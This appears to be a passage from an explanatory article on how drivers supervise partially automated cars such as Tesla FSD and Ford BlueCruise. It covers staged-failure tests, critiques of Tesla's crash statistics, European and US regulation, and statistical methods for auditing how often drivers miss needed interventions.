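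Limits on the automation's speed would be easier to enforce. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 87 metres to stop from 72 mph, the speed of the Philadelphia crash, but 34 metres from the posted limit of 45 mph. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car's collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

Ford responded that BlueCruise doesn't work above 80 mph and that version 1.4 and later require automatic emergency braking to be on, according to the news site ArcaMax. Neither would have made much difference here, because both cars were travelling below 80 mph and NTSB thinks their emergency braking probably couldn't handle a stationary car at night and at motorway speed. A useful speed cap would have to depend on the road and on how far ahead the car can detect an obstacle.

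Automatic limits also fail if the car doesn't detect that it has reached one. NHTSA suspects this may happen with Full Self-Driving in poor visibility.

### Training and staged failures

Training can teach drivers which situations the automation handles badly. Van den Beukel and colleagues cite studies in which drivers who knew a system's limits did fewer other tasks when traffic became more difficult. But training did not prevent the crashes on the Swedish track.

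In *Mind Over Matter*, Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) had 16 people near Gothenburg drive a Volvo that simulated both Level 2 and Level 3 automation. They explained each system beforehand and tried two displays, one redesigned to make the driver's responsibility clearer. Drivers misused the systems with either display, and some confused the modes. Novakazi and colleagues attribute much of this to what people already believed about automated cars. Having two levels in one car probably added to the confusion.

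Staged failures let drivers practise responding and test how well they do it. In the BMW experiment, 20 people drove hands-free on motorways around Phoenix, Arizona. A trained safety driver, who sat in the passenger seat with a second set of pedals, twice made the car drift towards an empty shoulder, first with a warning and later without one. All the drivers steered back. Among the 18 with usable video, responses took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds and were significantly slower without a warning, even though these drivers had already experienced one drift. Several cars put a wheel over the line, and the safety driver sometimes had to steady the car after a driver reacted strongly.

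Eight of the 18 drivers, seven of whom had never used partial automation before, said afterwards that the system, not the driver, was responsible for the driving. They still grabbed the wheel quickly, so correct beliefs may matter less for a visible steering error than for one the driver has to look out for. Witt and colleagues triggered the drifts only when the driver was attentive, so the experiment shows that attentive people can correct such an error but doesn't measure how often ordinary drivers would be attentive when it happened. Even for attentive drivers, 18 successes out of 18 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 15%.

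The industry guidance for test drivers says that companies should never stage failures in traffic. BMW's precautions reduced the risk, but most fleets don't have a car with two sets of controls, so they should stage failures on a closed track. An owner can at least practise taking over, and checking whether the automation is off, on a quiet road when nothing is wrong. This makes the movements familiar but gives no practice in noticing a failure.

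### Breaks and second operators

Shorter shifts reduce fatigue, but complacency can set in long before a driver is tired. A break every two hours would have come too late for the Swedish drivers or the Uber test driver. Rotating drivers between supervising and other work every half-hour would be more cautious, although each change uses up testing time and the new driver needs a few minutes to get used to the traffic.

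A second person can notice failures the driver misses, but the two are likely to trust the car in the same situations because they have watched it succeed on the same roads. If each misses 10% of failures independently, both will miss 1% of them, but if the second person catches only half of what the driver misses, both will miss 5%.

A second person without controls also has less time to notice a failure. If they take one second to call out and the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to respond, they have 1.8 of the motorway scene's 4.3 seconds to notice that the car hasn't braked. They are more useful for catching a driver who has picked up a phone, because that lapse is visible before any failure occurs.

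### Errors no driver can correct

Koopman uses the term "misbehaviours" for errors that develop too fast for an ordinary driver to correct, such as a sudden swerve. He distinguishes them from "limitations", which are predictable boundaries that the driver understands and can deal with comfortably.

Better driver monitoring can't make up for a car that swerves too fast for an attentive driver to correct in time. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared, it reaches the line after 1.9 seconds, and every driver in the BMW experiment would have responded by then. If it swerves at 3 metres per second squared, it reaches the line in 0.8 seconds, and it would have moved about 3 metres sideways, most of the way into the next lane, before the slowest of those drivers responded. These drivers were all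 paying attention, so even a perfect monitoring camera would have detected no inattention.

The manufacturer can turn some misbehaviours into limitations by restricting how hard the automation may steer or accelerate, but the car may then be unable to swerve around a child. A stronger manoeuvre is easier to justify when the car is responding to an obstacle it has identified with high confidence. However, the driver may not be able to tell such a manoeuvre from an error until it is over.

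Koopman's distinction also depends on where the driver's hands are. A car drifting at an intermediate rate might be manageable for a driver with a hand on the wheel but not for one with both hands in their lap. A manufacturer that allows hands-free driving therefore has to limit its automation to gentler errors than one that requires hands on the wheel.

### Whether supervised cars crash less

Manufacturers answer that supervision doesn't have to be perfect if the driver and the automation together crash less than a driver alone. Tesla makes this case in *Article 39*, its submission to European regulators. Tesla reports that on North American roads in 2025, cars using Full Self-Driving had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla considers this the most valid comparison because the cars and the recording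 equipment are the same.

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. Chance alone would shift a count that size by only about 7%. But drivers choose when to use the system, and Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for weather, traffic density, time of day or the complexity of the situation. It also acknowledges that its results are not causal estimates.

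An invented example shows how much this choice could matter on a single type of road. Suppose hard conditions are five times as dangerous per mile as easy ones, and automation has no effect on safety. If 30% of manual miles but only 10% of automated miles are in hard conditions, there will be 2.2 manual crashes for every 1.4 automated ones over the same distance. Automated driving will then appear 36% safer. A bias of this size would explain most of Tesla's smallest reduction but only about half of the largest.

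Tesla's comparison with the average American driver is much weaker, and Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* calls the company's report "marketing puffery". Reuters found that Tesla counted its own crashes when airbags deployed but national crashes when a vehicle was towed, which includes many milder crashes. Tesla says towing was the closest match in severity, although the same federal data record airbag deployments. A recalculation for Reuters cut the claimed advantage from about ten times to three. That recalculation still compares Teslas averaging about four years old with a national fleet averaging nearly 13, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment.

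Tesla also attributes a crash to the automation only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Five seconds covers most sudden failures, but in Wang and Zhou's recordings, about a quarter of closing situations were still unresolved five seconds after the driver took over. Senator Markey's office (2026) adds that Tesla's statistics may omit crashes severe enough to destroy the car's communications.

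IIHS (2024), however, found little evidence in crash records and insurance claims that partial automation prevents crashes. Its clearest results come from older BMW and Nissan models, so they are weak evidence about a 2026 car that drives through cities. Crash counts without mileage are also inconclusive. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 reported crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. That was a record, but miles driven with FSD had also grown about 4.5 times between 2024 and 2025.

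Tesla's data make it plausible that supervised FSD prevents some crashes, but don't establish how many. A manufacturer could measure this by giving a large group of volunteers randomly chosen days without the automation, as Strayer and colleagues did with 30 people. Even if the volunteers crashed less often on average with the automation, it could still be preventing many minor collisions while causing a few severe ones that drivers had no time to stop.

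### What rules and ratings demand

UN Regulation 171 sets binding rules for these systems in Europe. Tesla requested exemptions so that FSD could initiate lane changes and other manoeuvres without prompting the driver to hold the wheel, as long as the camera could see the driver. It also wanted FSD to start manoeuvres even when the system had detected that the driver was inattentive, corner harder than the rules allow, and sometimes exceed the speed limit to match traffic.

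To support these requests, Tesla reports that only 2.5% of 513 million automated lane changes came within seven seconds after a driver monitoring warning. That is still almost 13 million lane changes, and the figure leaves out any inattention that the camera missed. Tesla's engineers had also driven 793,000 miles in Europe without a collision caused by FSD. That record would be compatible with a true rate of one such collision per 264,000 miles, and the drivers were trained engineers rather than typical owners.

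The Dutch regulator RDW approved FSD in April 2026, after an 18-month assessment. Owners must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before using it. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that five more EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests. The assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how RDW judged the monitoring.

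The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA can instead investigate a possible defect and seek a recall, while NTSB can only make recommendations. After NHTSA investigated Autopilot, Tesla updated the software in 2023 to detect inattention better, and NHTSA is now examining whether the update was enough. The agency has also upgraded its BlueCruise investigation, which covers Mach-Es from 2021 to 2024, to an engineering analysis, which CBT News describes as a necessary step before a possible recall.

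Ratings have no legal force, but they put pressure on manufacturers. Of the 14 systems IIHS rated in March 2024, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The Tesla software it tested predates the 2023 recall, so Tesla's scores don't describe its current cars. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, also tests driver monitoring. NTSB describes both programmes as more stringent than anything the US government requires.

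| Rule or rating | What it asks for | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver monitoring, hands-on requests and limits on automated manoeuvres | No approval without an exemption |
| Euro NCAP | Driver monitoring that passes performance tests | Lower rating |
| IIHS | Gaze and hand monitoring, timed warnings, slowdown and lockout | Lower rating |
| NHTSA | No fixed monitoring standard | Possible recall after an investigation |

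Most of these requirements concern what the car does when it detects inattention, and none sets a maximum share of failures that drivers may miss.

### How to audit supervision

The miss rate is the share of necessary interventions that the driver failed to make. The total number of interventions doesn't measure this, because many interventions have nothing to do with safety.

To find missed interventions, a company has to review recordings of moments when the driver didn't intervene. It can search its logs for times when the automation braked very hard, crossed a painted line or let time-to-collision fall below three seconds. It can also review a random sample of driving to catch errors the search misses. Reviewers should see each recording only up to the point where the driver had to decide whether to intervene, so that a lucky outcome doesn't influence their judgment.

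Suppose the logs contain 10,000 such moments. Reviewers watch 500 at random and find four in which the driver should have acted, which suggests about 80 missed interventions overall. If drivers made 320 needed interventions over the same period, the miss rate is 80 out of 400, or 20%. With only four cases found, the true rate could be between about 6% and 39%, so the company should review more recordings before drawing conclusions about its drivers.

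Staged failures give a cleaner measure because the company knows exactly when the driver needed to act. But a small test can't distinguish a good team from a mediocre one. The table compares a team that misses 5% of failures with one that misses 10%.

| Staged failures | Most misses allowed | Chance that the 5% team passes | Chance that the 10% team passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 36% | 12% |
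| 50 | 1 | 28% | 3% |
| 100 | 4 | 44% | 2% |
| 200 | 12 | 80% | 3% |

Catching all 20 of 20 staged failures is weak evidence that a team supervises well, because a team with a 10% miss rate would do so about one time in eight. To nearly always fail that team, yet pass a team with a 5% miss rate four times out of five, a test needs about 200 staged failures. To show that training had cut the miss rate from 10% to 5%, a company would need about 340 staged failures before the training and another 340 after it.

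Those numbers are valid only if every test is independent. If ten drivers take 20 tests each, some will be consistently better than others. With a correlation of 0.1 between tests of the same driver, 200 tests provide only as much information as about 69 independent ones. Testing many drivers a few times each is better. It is also better not to tell them when the tests will happen, because people who expect a failure within the next ten minutes will watch more closely than usual.

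Private owners can't be tested like this, but the car's manufacturer could review recordings from a sample of consenting drivers. Outsiders would still need data to check the results. The NTSB wants new Level 2 cars to record when the automation was on, what alerts it gave and which faults occurred, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes.

The audit should also check how much margin remained after each takeover, including the lowest time-to-collision, the hardest braking and whether the car left its lane. The share of takeovers below a fixed margin is more useful than an average, which can hide a few very late responses. If the share of a fleet's takeovers with a time-to-collision below two seconds rises from 4%, about the level in Wang and Zhou's data, to 8% on the same routes with the same software, the drivers are probably noticing problems later or waiting longer to act. Video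 of their faces and hands can help determine which.
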